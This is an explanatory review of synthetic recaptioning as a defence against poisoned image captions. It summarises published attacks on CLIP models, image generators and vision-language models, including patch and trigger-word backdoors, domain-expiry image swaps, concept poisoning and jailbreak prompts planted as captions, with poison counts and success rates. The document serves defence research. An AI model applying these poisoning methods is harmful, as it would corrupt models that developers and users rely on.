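# Synthetic recaptioning as a defence against poisoned image captions

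## Image-caption pairs and what an attacker gains by writing the caption

Synthetic recaptioning replaces the text found beside a web image with a description that a model writes from the image. Developers of image generators adopted it to get better captions. It may also defend against data poisoning, in which someone plants examples in a training set to change how the resulting model behaves. Researchers have measured poisoning through scraped captions many times but recaptioning as a remedy much less often, and much of the case for it is inferred from how the attacks work.

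Suppose a hobbyist's web page has a photograph of a dog on a beach, with the alt-text (the text a web page attaches to an image) "our spaniel at the seaside". A crawler collects the photograph and the alt-text as one training pair. The owner of the page then changes the alt-text to "a kid playing with a basketball". Sighted visitors notice nothing, because browsers load alt-text only when the picture fails to appear, as Shan, Ding and colleagues observed in *Nightshade* (2023). The next crawler collects a photograph of a dog with a caption about basketball.

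Recaptioning would replace that line in the training set with text from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and produces text. Given the photograph, the VLM, called the captioner in this role, would output something like "a brown spaniel running on wet sand". The page's owner would still control the image but not the caption, so the value of the defence depends first on how much an attacker gains by writing the caption.

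### How models learn from pairs

CLIP is a model that gives matching images and texts similar vectors, a vector being a list of numbers that marks a position in space. OpenAI trained the original on 400 million pairs from the internet, and people use CLIP models to classify pictures, search them and filter other datasets. The model has two parts, an image encoder and a text encoder. Training takes a batch of pairs, often about a thousand, and compares every image in it with every caption. It then adjusts both encoders so that each image's vector moves toward the vector of its own caption and away from the others. For an image xᵢ that arrived with caption tᵢ, the quantity to minimise is

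L(i) = −log [ exp(s(xᵢ, tᵢ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(s(xᵢ, tₖ)/τ) ]

where s is the similarity of the two vectors, k runs over all captions in the batch, and τ is a scale factor that training also tunes. L(i) approaches zero when the image's own caption scores far above the rest. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, write out the full loss, which averages this term with a mirror-image term that compares each caption with every image. In both terms, an image's "own" caption is simply the one that came with it. Whether it describes the picture appears nowhere in the formula.

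A trained CLIP model can classify pictures without further training. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", and the model chooses the class whose sentence lies nearest to the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and the success rates for CLIP below refer to it unless otherwise noted. A false caption that moves the spaniel's vector toward basketball therefore produces a wrong answer without the attacker doing anything more.

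Text-to-image models use the same pairs in the opposite direction, to generate images from text. They are usually diffusion models, which are trained to recover an image from a noisy version of it, with the caption as a guide. Over many pairs, the model learns to associate words with visual content, and it can then generate an image from pure noise and a prompt. False captions teach it to associate a word with the wrong images. Shan and colleagues say that the training sets for such models contain 500 million to 5 billion scraped images, and that curators typically remove only pairs with insufficient text or text that an automatic alignment model scores as a poor match for the image.

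### Poisons, backdoors and triggers

A downstream model is any model trained on the captioned pairs, such as a CLIP model or an image generator. The simplest attack on one is targeted poisoning, which aims at a single chosen input, for example to make the model identify one particular photograph of a spaniel as a basketball. A backdoor is broader because it affects any image or text that contains a chosen trigger, which may be a small patch of pixels, an object or a phrase. The planted behaviour appears only when the trigger is present. In both cases the attacker picks a target caption, the text that the model should associate with, or produce for, the chosen image or trigger. Attack success rate is the fraction of trials in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, though a trial can be a separately trained model in one study and a generated picture in another.

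How well recaptioning works depends heavily on whether the caption of a planted pair fits its image. A dog photograph with a caption about basketball is a mismatched-caption poison, which the literature calls "dirty-label". A photograph of a real basketball game with an accurate caption and a trigger patch in the corner is an accurate-caption poison, or "clean-label". In that case all the harm lies in the image, and an accurate new caption would repeat the target word.

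Huang and colleagues ran both kinds against CLIP models that they trained on 2.3 million web pairs, with "banana" as the target and a 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white patch as the trigger. When they could rewrite captions, they needed to poison only 0.01% of the pairs, about 230, to make a model with the ResNet-50 image encoder label every patched test image a banana. They then left the captions unchanged and put the patch only on images whose captions already contained "banana". At 0.07%, about 1,600 pairs, this attack succeeded on 95% of patched images. With a different image encoder, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the accurate-caption attack succeeded on only 19%, while the mismatched version reached 99.8% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. Because the poisoning rates differ between attacks, these results do not isolate the effect of the text. They do suggest that writing the caption reduced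 the number of poisoned pairs needed or made the backdoor more dependable, and that on ResNet-50 an attacker could succeed without it.

### Who controls the image, the text, or both

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, set the threat model that most later work on CLIP follows. The attacker can only add a small number of examples to the training data, and has no access to the data or algorithm of whoever later builds a classifier on top of the model. Earlier attacks on supervised classifiers, which learn from human-assigned labels, needed to poison a share of the data that would amount to about a million images in CLIP's training set. Carlini and Terzis thought that unrealistic and assumed 100 to 10,000 times fewer poisoned images. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ToxicTextCLIP*, assume between 1 and 10,000 planted samples. They state explicitly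 that the attacker does not know the model's architecture or training procedure and has no guarantee that the crawler will collect the samples.

Within those limits, an attacker may control the image, the caption or both. Whoever publishes a page before the crawl controls both. An attacker can also change only the caption, as Yao and colleagues do when they take ordinary images from public sites and substitute their own text. Once a dataset exists, an attacker can gain control of the image alone. Large collections such as LAION-400M are distributed as lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that whoever owns a listed domain at the time of download, for instance by buying it after it expired, can serve a different image while the caption in the list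 stays the same.

An attacker who cannot change the captions can still create a mismatch by replacing the images. Carlini and colleagues searched LAION-400M for images that were hosted on domains for sale and had captions already naming the class they wanted. Other people had written these captions in good faith. The researchers then replaced the images with poisoned ones in their own copy of the dataset. With 1,000 replaced images, 0.00025% of the dataset, they succeeded 60% of the time in making CLIP give a particular image the wrong label they had chosen.

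Researchers disagree slightly about whether images or text are more practical to poison. Huang and colleagues generally favour images at web scale, citing the work on link lists. Yao and colleagues favour text, because sites and data pipelines crop and compress images, which can destroy a pixel trigger, while a sentence usually passes through intact. The better choice depends largely on when the attacker acts. Before the crawl, an attacker can write text freely and expect it to last, but once the link list is public, only the image can be changed.

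### The attack of Carlini and Terzis

Carlini and Terzis were the first to study poisoning and backdoors in models of CLIP's type, and they said plainly that the attack required no new technical idea. For targeted poisoning, they took one image and paired it with many captions that named the wrong class. For a backdoor, they used many different images, each with the same small checkerboard patch, so that the poison set was

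P = {(xᵢ with patch, c) : c in the caption set}

They built the caption set by searching the training data for text that contained the target word. For "basketball", this found some poor captions, such as one about a hoop with no net beside a rural house, but enough good ones for the attack to work, such as "basketball point guard attempts a dunk against sports team". In the targeted attack, they also tried the 80 stock phrases that CLIP users use for zero-shot classification, such as "a toy basketball". The same two methods appear in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025), a paper on defences.

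The main experiments used Conceptual Captions, a public set of 3 million captioned web images, and an open-source version of CLIP. For targeted poisoning, the success rate was the share of 32 trained models that put the chosen image in the chosen class, one of the 1,000 in the ImageNet benchmark. Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million gave a success rate of about 40%, and 15 in a second dataset of 15 million pairs gave 20%. The backdoor needed more poisoned data, with 300 patched images, or 0.01% of the dataset, giving a success rate of about 50%. The patch covered less than 1% of each image. None of the poisoned models lost a statistically significant amount of ordinary accuracy, so a developer who checked only the usual benchmark would have seen nothing wrong.

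Huang and colleagues reported 100% success at the same poisoning rate, but they used a different optimiser and learning rate, which may explain the gap. A review by Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026), *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, credits Carlini and Terzis with success above 90%, but Carlini and Terzis report much lower success with either 3 or 300 poisons.

Carlini and Terzis argue from the training objective that an attacker should give a poisoned image many different false captions rather than repeat one. Training can bring an image and its caption together by moving either one's vector, but the attack works only if the image's vector moves. Otherwise, a picture of a dog captioned as basketball stays near other dog images. If every poison repeats the same caption, moving either vector lowers the loss. If thirty captions all mention basketball in different words, the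 text encoder would have to shift thirty vectors, some of which clean pairs presumably hold in place, so moving the one image vector is simpler. If this reasoning is right, the attacker benefits from being able to vary the false captions, which takes almost no effort on the open web.

Data pipelines often remove exact duplicates, but an attacker can evade this by adding faint noise to each copy of the image or swapping a few words in each caption. Carlini and Terzis report that neither change weakens the attack.

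They also tested whether the same number of poisons would have less effect in a larger dataset. Measuring full success rates for every setting would have taken too much compute, so they compared the similarity between the vectors of two patched images with that between two ordinary ones. In a backdoored model, patched images had a typical similarity of 0.78, against about 0.1 for pairs of ordinary images. With 300 poisons, the effect stayed almost constant as the dataset grew from 50,000 to 3 million image-caption pairs. With 75, it stayed steady up to 1 million pairs and weakened at 2 and 3 million. So the number of poisons seems to matter more than their share, at least above some threshold, though 3 million pairs is small by current standards. The result from replacing 1,000 images in LAION-400M extends this finding to a dataset more than a hundred times larger, but only for targeted poisoning.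 Larger models were easier to backdoor. A network with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, and one with 30 million learned it every time.

Later work improved the captions. Yao and colleagues noticed that captions for the target class often describe backgrounds that have little to do with the class, which weakens the association. They ranked existing captions by how well the background words suited the target, then used a text generator to write similar ones. Against models trained on a million pairs, with 35 texts for each of 24 chosen images, their method succeeded on 23 images (95.8%), while an earlier caption-swapping method succeeded on 15 (62.5%). The sample is small, but the gap is wide and is due entirely to the wording of the captions.

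An attacker who writes the captions can also plant a trigger phrase in them. Yao and colleagues added the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to captions that didn't describe boats and paired those captions with pictures of boats. In the poisoned model, search queries ending in that sentence returned a boat as the first result 98.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% in a clean model.

Backdoors may also form without an attacker. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar pictures in Conceptual Captions, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. Using optimisation, they found a patch that acted as a trigger for that caption on 92% of test images in their own model and 99% in a publicly released one. Optimised patches can fool clean models too, so those rates are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they look. The repetition was counted directly, however,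 and at 0.03% of the dataset it exceeds the 0.01% that was enough for the deliberate attacks.

### Why image generators need few poisons

Shan and colleagues argued that a few hundred poisoned pictures could be enough to corrupt part of what an image generator learns, even if it trains on hundreds of millions. To corrupt what the model draws for "dog", an attacker has to outweigh only the clean pairs that teach it about dogs. Those pairs are a tiny part of the training data, which Shan and colleagues call concept sparsity.

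Shan and colleagues measured how often concepts appear in LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million image-caption pairs widely used to train image generators, by treating each noun in the captions as a concept. More than 92% of concepts each appeared with less than 0.04% of the images, or fewer than 240,000. "Dog" reached 0.1%, "night" 0.22% and "alien" 0.0087%. Related words add to the clean supply, since a model also learns something about dogs from pictures of puppies and wolves. When Shan and colleagues grouped words of similar meaning, the shares rose, but more than 92% of concepts stayed below 0.2%.

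A simple attack uses false alt-text and unaltered pictures. The attacker picks a concept to corrupt, such as "dog", and an unrelated concept to replace it, such as "cat". They then collect captions that mention dogs but not cats, and pair them with pictures that show cats but not dogs. A model trained on enough of these pairs draws cats when the prompt asks for dogs.

Shan and colleagues tried this on 121 concepts, 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They counted an attack as a success when a CLIP classifier assigned the generated picture to a concept other than the one in the prompt, or when human raters judged that the prompt described the picture badly. With clean models, the classifier assigned pictures to the wrong concept less than 8% of the time.

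| Model under attack | Mismatched pairs added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model trained from scratch on 1 million pairs | 500 | 77% by classifier, 82% by human raters |
| Same | 1,000 | 92% by classifier, 98% by human raters |
| Stable Diffusion V2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, each updated with 100,000 new pairs | 750 | 85% |
| Same | 1,000 | over 90% |

These are strong results for so crude a method, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The model trained from scratch saw an average of only 2,260 clean pairs related to each concept, so 500 poisons equalled more than a fifth of that number. The three commercial-scale models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 clean pairs, which makes their collapse more striking. However, the poisons were added during an update of only 100,000 pairs, in which even a common word like "dog" would appear only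 about a hundred times by chance. An attacker with 1,000 false pairs would outnumber the clean ones ten to one in that update. Nobody in this work trained a generator from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs with a few hundred poisons among them, so the claim that concept sparsity makes full-scale training equally fragile remains an extrapolation.

The optimised version of Shan and colleagues' attack needed more poisoned samples in proportion to the clean data about the concept, whereas Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned samples stayed almost as effective as the clean dataset grew. This is probably because their trigger, a checkerboard patch, appears in no clean picture, so nothing in the rest of the dataset contradicts the false association, while every correctly captioned picture of a dog weakens a false association with dogs. If so, a backdoor with an unusual trigger should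 survive growth in the dataset better than an attack on a common word. Rarer concepts were also easier to corrupt in the tests on generators, which fits this explanation.

Shan and colleagues concede that the false-alt-text attack has one clear weakness, because an automatic check of image against text can catch a picture of a cat with a caption about a dog. Their optimised images, which gave Nightshade its name, instead keep a caption that fits what a person sees.

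## How recaptioning works and where it is used

Recaptioning keeps the image from a mismatched pair and replaces the text, whereas an automatic check discards both. For an image x with alt-text t, a captioner g turns the pair (x, t) into (x, g(x)), which does not depend on t. However, developers have built several versions of recaptioning, and some of them still use t.

### One photograph through the pipeline

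In *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2024) generated new captions for DataComp-1B, a public collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. One of its photographs shows a small bird on a branch and has the alt-text "Western Kingbird".

The bird photograph first had to pass filtering. The curators of DataComp-1B started with 12.8 billion pairs and removed unsafe images, duplicates and pairs whose image and alt-text matched poorly when scored with a CLIP model. The original alt-text therefore affected whether the photograph entered the dataset, even though Li and colleagues later replaced that text. Alibaba's developers also filtered first for the image generator they describe in *Z-Image* (2025), discarding pairs with a low match score before captioning the remaining images.

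Other developers filter on the image alone. For *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) collected 110.6 million openly licensed pictures from Flickr and Wikimedia. They removed very small, blurred, blank and unsafe images, then used a copy-detection model to find and remove near-duplicates, leaving 101.3 million images.

Next, the captioner receives the picture and a written instruction, the prompt. Li and colleagues built their captioner from three parts. A CLIP image encoder turns the picture into vectors, two small layers convert those vectors into input for a language model, and the language model writes the caption one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Their prompt was "Please generate a detailed caption of this image. Please be as descriptive as possible." The new caption for the kingbird no longer named the species. It began "A small, gray and yellow bird with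 a black beak and black eyes" and went on to describe the branch and the feathers.

Developers then check caption quality, though often on a sample. Li and colleagues had GPT-4V, a commercial VLM from OpenAI, rate 10,000 image-caption pairs from 1 to 5 for fluency and fit to the image. The average rating rose from 3.71 with alt-text to 4.14 with the new captions. Chandrasegaran and colleagues tested four candidate captioners before the main run. Human annotators corrected captions for 1,520 images, and a language model scored the captioners against the corrected text.

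Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter check. One model extracts any text in the picture, and another identifies named characters, landmarks, brands and artworks. The captioner uses both results as extra input. The pipeline then compares the finished caption with those results, and only image-caption pairs that pass enter the training set. For Z-Image, human and AI reviewers check samples of captions, experts correct the rejected captions, and the developers retrain the captioner on the corrections.

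Finally, the pipeline stores each image with its caption. Chandrasegaran and colleagues packed their images, captions and licence details into 8,000 archive files of about 12,500 images each. The archives contain the images themselves rather than links, which prevents the image swaps that Carlini and colleagues described. Chandrasegaran and colleagues give protection from this kind of poisoning as one reason for the format.

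### How the prompt changes the caption

Chandrasegaran and colleagues wrote four prompts and assigned one to each image. In the finished dataset, 1% of captions are lists of tags, 45% are short, 45% medium and 9% long. For the kingbird, the tag prompt might produce "brown branch, small bird, yellow feathers", and the short one "A small grey and yellow bird sits on a brown branch in front of green leaves." The medium prompt asks for two or three sentences that include the layout of the scene, and the long prompt for five to seven, with enough detail for someone to picture it over the phone. All four tell the captioner to use only what is clearly visible and not to guess. *SeFi-Image* (2026) used a similar instruction, telling the captioner to leave out or hedge anything it was unsure of.

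Prompts differ more over text inside the picture. If the kingbird photograph had a small watermark with the photographer's name, the long GPIC prompt would have the captioner copy the name, while the other three would have it leave the name out. Alibaba's Z-Image captioner first transcribes all the text it finds and then writes a caption that includes it, because the developers found this helped the generator draw lettering accurately. The captioner for Qwen-Image, another Alibaba generator, records watermarks and visible text in separate fields from the visual description, according to *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation. A prompt that calls for transcription lets whoever made the picture put words into the caption without changing the alt-text.

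Developers must also decide which version of the image to caption. Chandrasegaran and colleagues captioned whole images but trained their test generator on random crops, so a caption could mention something outside the crop. In *i1*, Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoided this by captioning the same central square of each image that their generator trained on.

Caption length in training affects how a generator responds to prompts. Zeng and colleagues trained generators on different mixtures of one-sentence and one-paragraph captions, then tested them on GenEval, a benchmark with short prompts. The generator trained only on short captions scored 0.47, and the one trained only on long captions scored 0.17. When a language model expanded the test prompts into paragraphs, the scores rose to 0.60 and 0.73. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained their final generator on long captions alone and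 had a language model expand users' prompts. Expanding prompts removes one reason for keeping alt-text, its resemblance to the short prompts people type.

The same prompt can also give different captions for one image, depending on how the captioner chooses each token. Li and colleagues always took the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each image had one fixed caption. They limited captions to 128 tokens, and the new captions averaged almost five times the length of the alt-text. A captioner that picks at random among the likely tokens can write several captions for the same image. Zeng and colleagues stored up to five per image and found that extra captions helped most when there were few images. Tencent's developers stored each description in separate fields, including artistic style, lighting, named entities and four levels of detail. They sampled and combined these fields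 during training to produce captions of about 30 to 1,000 words.

### Four designs

The designs differ in what they do with the alt-text. In the table, r is a language model that takes only text as input, and q, the retained share, is the fraction of training captions that are still the original alt-text. All captions except the alt-text are invented to show the differences.

| Design | Training caption | Possible result for the kingbird |
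|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | g(x) | "A small grey and yellow bird sits on a brown branch." |
| Mixing with alt-text | t with probability q, otherwise g(x) | "Western Kingbird" on some occasions, the sentence above on others |
| Captioner also reads the alt-text | g(x, t) | "A western kingbird with yellow feathers sits on a brown branch." |
| Language model rewrites the alt-text | r(t) | "A photograph of a western kingbird, a songbird of open country." |

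If the page's owner had instead written a false caption about basketball, full replacement would discard it, a rewriting model would improve its wording but keep the false content, and the other two designs could let some of that content through.

Zeng et al. and Chandrasegaran et al. used full replacement, the simplest design to describe. With this design, the new caption names a bird's species only if the captioner recognises it.

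Each time an image came up in training, Li and colleagues used its alt-text with probability q and its new caption otherwise, so the same image could appear with either one at different times. They used q = 0.8 for most of their CLIP experiments because CLIP models classified images less accurately with less alt-text, but they trained their largest image generator only on new captions (q = 0). They also tried joining the two captions into one, which kept the alt-text in every pair.

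In the third design, the captioner can use the alt-text for facts that are hard to see and the image for everything else. In *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026), a study of image search, a captioner received 500,000 images with their original captions. For each image, it wrote five short accurate captions, five deliberately false ones for contrast, and a paragraph of three to six sentences. A second VLM scored the paragraph from 0 to 10 for faithfulness to the image, and if the score was below 5, the captioner tried again, up to three times. The second VLM could catch a paragraph that followed the original caption too closely. However, each training sample also included the original caption, so a false one would still have reached the downstream model.

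Some developers give the captioner other information about where a picture came from. For *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a set of Arabic AI models, one model described each image with the help of "contextual signals". A language model then received details such as the image's source and the search term used to find it, and wrote about ten captions. Alibaba's developers gave the Z-Image captioner "meta information" so that it would name people, landmarks and events correctly, but they do not say whether this included alt-text. Their design belongs in the third row of the table if it did, and in the first if it did not.

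Li and colleagues cite LaCLIP as an example of the fourth design, which uses a language model such as ChatGPT to rewrite existing captions. This varies the wording without the computation needed to process images. The language model cannot detect that a caption is false, because it receives only the text. It may also add details that the photograph does not show, such as the open country in the kingbird example.

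Developers can combine designs. In *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's team divided the data into image-text pairs that used the website's text, captions from a Qwen-VL captioner, or a combination of the two. They kept the website's text partly for names the captioner missed, such as those of plants and cartoon characters. They also used two CLIP-type models to remove mismatched pairs.

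### Better captions as the motive

Recaptioning began as a way to clean up web data. In 2022, researchers at Salesforce released BLIP, a system in which one model wrote new captions for web images and another discarded poor captions, whether original or new. Later that year LAION, the organisation behind LAION-400M, used BLIP to caption about 600 million web images and released the results as LAION-COCO. The practice spread among makers of image generators after 2023, when OpenAI reported that training on descriptive captions from a VLM made DALL-E 3 follow prompts better.

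Li and colleagues tested this openly by training one generator on alt-text and another on new captions alone. With detailed prompts, GPT-4V gave the alt-text generator's images an average rating of 1.40 and the other generator's 2.53, on the same five-point scale as before. FID, a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, also improved, from 36.2 to 27.8 (lower is better). With ordinary short prompts, however, FID worsened from 32.5 to 37.6. The benefit depended on prompts resembling the new captions, which fits what Zeng and colleagues later found about length.

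Developers do not seem to have adopted recaptioning for security. Chandrasegaran and colleagues rejected alt-text because it is "often unavailable, noisy, or weakly aligned with image content". They add that generated captions avoid releasing toxic or personally identifying text from the source pages, a safety benefit separate from resistance to poisoning. The experiments that persuaded developers measured picture quality, prompt following and search, and included no deliberately poisoned image-caption pairs.

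### The cost of a billion captions

Chandrasegaran and colleagues used about 1,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 processors to caption their corpus of about 101 million images. At that rate, captioning a billion images would take about 15,000 hours. It would cost roughly $30,000 at $2 an hour, the approximate rental price that Alibaba's developers give for the similar H800. Alibaba's developers used 314,000 hours to train Z-Image, about twenty times the estimate for captioning a billion images.

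This estimate is near the low end, because 90% of the GPIC captions were short or medium and the captioner, Qwen3-VL-4B, had only 4 billion parameters. Chandrasegaran and colleagues chose it over a model with 30 billion parameters that scored only slightly higher for overall accuracy (1.73 versus 1.68 out of 2). Zeng and colleagues chose the larger model after finding that the choice of captioner substantially affected the generator. Longer captions and several captions per image would also raise the cost.

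Li and colleagues estimated that extending captioning with GPT-4V, a commercial model, to billions of images would multiply the cost by more than 10,000, and Chandrasegaran and colleagues ruled out closed models as too expensive. Cost is probably one reason so many developers use captioners with public weights, which anyone can download and run.

### Who uses recaptioning

In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) reviewed the papers and official documentation of 13 popular image generators released between October 2022 and October 2024. For three of them, SDXL, Lumina-T2X and FLUX, they found no concrete information about the training data or the source of the captions. Nine of the other ten explicitly used images from the internet.

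All eight documented generators from DALL-E 3 onward were trained with captions written by a VLM. OpenAI and Google used their own private captioners, and the other six generators used VLMs with public weights. The survey recorded whether developers used a VLM for captions, but not how much alt-text they kept, so a generator trained on half alt-text would count the same as one trained on none.

More recent projects continue the pattern, including JoyAI-Image, a generator from the Chinese retailer JD that *Visual Generation in the New Era* covers.

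| Project | Source | Captioner | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, 2025 | *Qwen-Image Technical Report* | Qwen-VL | Website text, new captions and combinations |
| HunyuanImage 3.0, 2025 | *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* | Tencent's own pipeline | English and Chinese, about 30 to 1,000 words |
| Z-Image, 2025 | *Z-Image* | Alibaba's Z-Captioner | Tags, three lengths and imitation user prompts |
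| JoyAI-Image, 2026 | *Visual Generation in the New Era* | Qwen3-VL-8B | Three lengths and a structured form |
| GPIC dataset, 2026 | Chandrasegaran and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B | Tags and three lengths |
| i1, 2026 | Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | Long only, one to five per image |

The developers of these projects chose to publish their methods, and private generators may differ. There is less evidence about CLIP-type models, since Wu and colleagues surveyed only generators. In the two examples above, Li and colleagues and *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* both kept original captions in the training data.

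Four of the six projects in the table used captioners from Alibaba's Qwen-VL family, as did *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions*. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack on one captioner could affect every model that depends on it.

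## What replacing every caption removes

Full replacement is the easiest design to reason about, because the alt-text has no route into the training caption. Write the scraped dataset as

D = {(x₁, t₁), (x₂, t₂), …, (xₙ, tₙ)}

and the recaptioned one as

D* = {(x₁, g(x₁)), (x₂, g(x₂)), …, (xₙ, g(xₙ))}

If an attacker rewrites some of the texts but leaves the images alone, D* does not change, because it contains no tᵢ. A developer who trains on D* gets the same model as without the attack, apart from the ordinary randomness of training, no matter how many captions the attacker rewrote or how cleverly. A filter is weaker in this respect because it has to classify each text, and an attacker can word a text to pass.

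An attacker who also publishes new images changes D*, since each image x adds a pair (x, g(x)). But a model can learn the target caption from that pair only if the captioner generates it. This happens if the image really shows the target, if the attacker has altered the image so that the captioner misdescribes it, or if the captioner itself is faulty. The argument therefore assumes that the captioner is neither faulty nor poisoned, that it describes the image correctly, and that no alt-text is kept in the training caption or given to the captioner.

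Occasional mistakes by the captioner let few poisons through. If an attacker plants m images and the captioner accidentally names the target with probability p for each one, about m × p poisons survive on average. With 300 images and a probability of one in a thousand, that is 0.3 poisons. Mistakes are dangerous when an attacker can cause them reliably.

When developers filter on alt-text before recaptioning, as with DataComp-1B, the attacker's text still affects whether an image is kept, but not its final caption. This helps the developer against mismatched-caption poisons, because either the filter drops the pair or the captioner corrects the caption.

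### A patch backdoor, before and after

Carlini and Terzis planted their backdoor with 300 patched images among 3 million. Suppose an attacker does the same with "banana" as the target, choosing 300 unrelated photographs, pasting the same small checkerboard into each and giving each a caption about bananas. Three of the pairs might look like this (all captions are invented):

| Patched photograph | Attacker's caption | New caption |
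|---|---|---|
| Dog on a beach | "a ripe banana on a plate" | "A brown dog runs on wet sand." |
| Parked car | "banana for sale at a market stall" | "A red car stands on a narrow street." |
| Church | "a bunch of bananas in a bowl" | "A stone church under a grey sky." |

The 300 photographs share only the patch, and the attacker's captions for them share only the mention of bananas. During CLIP training, the image encoder can therefore lower the loss on all 300 pairs by learning a single rule, that the patch means banana. That rule holds for every patched image in the training set.

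After recaptioning, the patched photograph of a dog has a caption about a dog, and the patched photograph of a church has a caption about a church. The captions now vary as much as the photographs do, so the patch no longer helps the encoder pick the right caption out of a batch. If one photograph in 5,000 shows a banana (an invented figure), the share of patched images with a banana caption falls from 100% to about 0.02%, the same as for images without the patch. Moving all patched images toward "banana" would now raise the loss on nearly every one of them. The 300 patched images may even help a little, by training the encoder to ignore the patch.

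Researchers could test this reasoning. In the backdoored models of Carlini and Terzis, the vectors of patched images were much more similar to one another than those of ordinary images. If recaptioning works as described, that difference should almost disappear.

If the attacker instead patched 300 photographs of bananas, an honest captioner would restore the link by writing "banana" for each of them.

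### If the new caption mentions the patch

The checkerboard is so small that a captioner asked for one short sentence would probably leave it out. A captioner asked for every detail might write "A brown dog runs on wet sand, with a small black-and-white checked square in the corner." CLIP would then learn to connect the patch with the words "checked square", which describe it correctly. It might become slightly more likely to label a patched photograph as something that looks like a checkerboard, such as a crossword puzzle, but not as a banana.

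Mentioning the patch in captions probably helps an image generator, which can then learn to draw a checked square when a user asks for one. If the captions leave the patch out, the generator has no word to attach it to and may occasionally draw one in an ordinary picture.

The captioner could also misread the patch in the same way every time, for example as a QR code. The 300 captions would then share a phrase that the attacker never wrote, and the downstream model would associate the patch with QR codes. An attacker who knew which captioner a developer used could look for a patch that the captioner reliably mistakes for the target. The argument about D* does not cover this kind of attack through the image.

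### False captions for one image

Targeted poisoning should fail for the same reason. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) gives an example with 15 copies of a deer photograph, each with a different caption about trucks. A captioner would replace all 15 captions with descriptions of the deer. The downstream model would still be trained on that photograph too often, but always with a fitting caption. The attacker would also lose the varied false wording that Carlini and Terzis recommend.

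### Carefully written poison text

To choose captions whose backgrounds suited the target class, Yao and colleagues first had to separate the background words from the rest. They deleted up to a fixed number of words from a caption in every possible combination and, using a public CLIP model, scored what remained as

score = similarity to the image − similarity to the class name

The highest-scoring remainder is the background. For "a yellow banana on a wooden kitchen table", it might be "on a wooden kitchen table".

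The poisoned captions came from a text generator that also received the images, and they read more smoothly than ordinary web text. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, averaged 409, compared with 755 for the original captions. A filter that removed odd-sounding text would probably discard many clean captions before it reached the poisoned ones, but replacing every caption removes the poisoned ones however well they read.

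Yao and colleagues also planted the rare word "zx" as a trigger, using 20 pictures of boats with five texts each. In the poisoned model, 92.7% of search queries ending in "zx" returned a boat first. After full replacement, the boat pictures would have captions about boats, and "zx" would appear only if the letters were visible in the picture and the captioner copied them. Without the trigger in the training text, the model would not learn to link "zx" with boats. Yao and colleagues tested other defences, so this is an inference.

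### Trigger words in image generators

A backdoor can make an image generator draw the wrong thing when a prompt contains a trigger word. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, built several backdoors into Stable Diffusion. For one of them, they changed "cat" to "dog" in the captions of cat pictures and added a trigger. The finished model draws a dog when given "A dog sits in an opened overturned umbrella", but draws a cat if the trigger is added to that prompt. The attack needed at most 500 pictures of the two animals.

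If someone published those pairs on the web, a captioner would remove both changes. The new caption would mention a cat in an umbrella, with no trigger. In another version, Zhai and colleagues put a patch on the images and the trigger in the text. Recaptioning would leave the patched images in the dataset but separate them from the trigger, so a user could no longer produce the patch with the trigger.

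However, Zhai and colleagues did more than plant data. They assume an attacker who controls training, such as a cloud company hired to do it or someone who publishes a ready-made model for others to adapt. Their training loss combines two terms:

L = λ × (loss on the backdoor) + (1 − λ) × (difference from a clean model on ordinary prompts)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Recaptioning offers no protection against this attacker, who can put any text beside any image after the captioner has finished. Nor do their results establish that the captions alone would plant the backdoor in a model that somebody else trains, because the altered loss was part of the attack.

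If a model already has such a backdoor, a related defence is to rewrite the user's prompt. *PEPPER* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the prompt with one that differs in meaning but should produce a similar-looking picture, and adds unobtrusive details. This breaks up the trigger and moves the prompt away from neighbouring words that the backdoor also affects. Chew, Lu and colleagues report that the method works particularly well against attacks on the text encoder and needs no access to the model's weights. *Sealing The Backdoor* (2025) instead removes the backdoor by further training, using knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output. Both methods apply to a finished model, whereas recaptioning would keep the trigger out of the training data.

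### Harmful instructions in place of captions

If the downstream model is itself a VLM, a planted caption can undermine its safety training as well as mislabel a picture. In *ImgTrojan*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) replaced image descriptions with jailbreak prompts, which are texts written to make a model ignore its safety training. After training on the altered data, LLaVA-v1.5, a VLM with public weights, complied with harmful requests when a user supplied one of the poisoned images.

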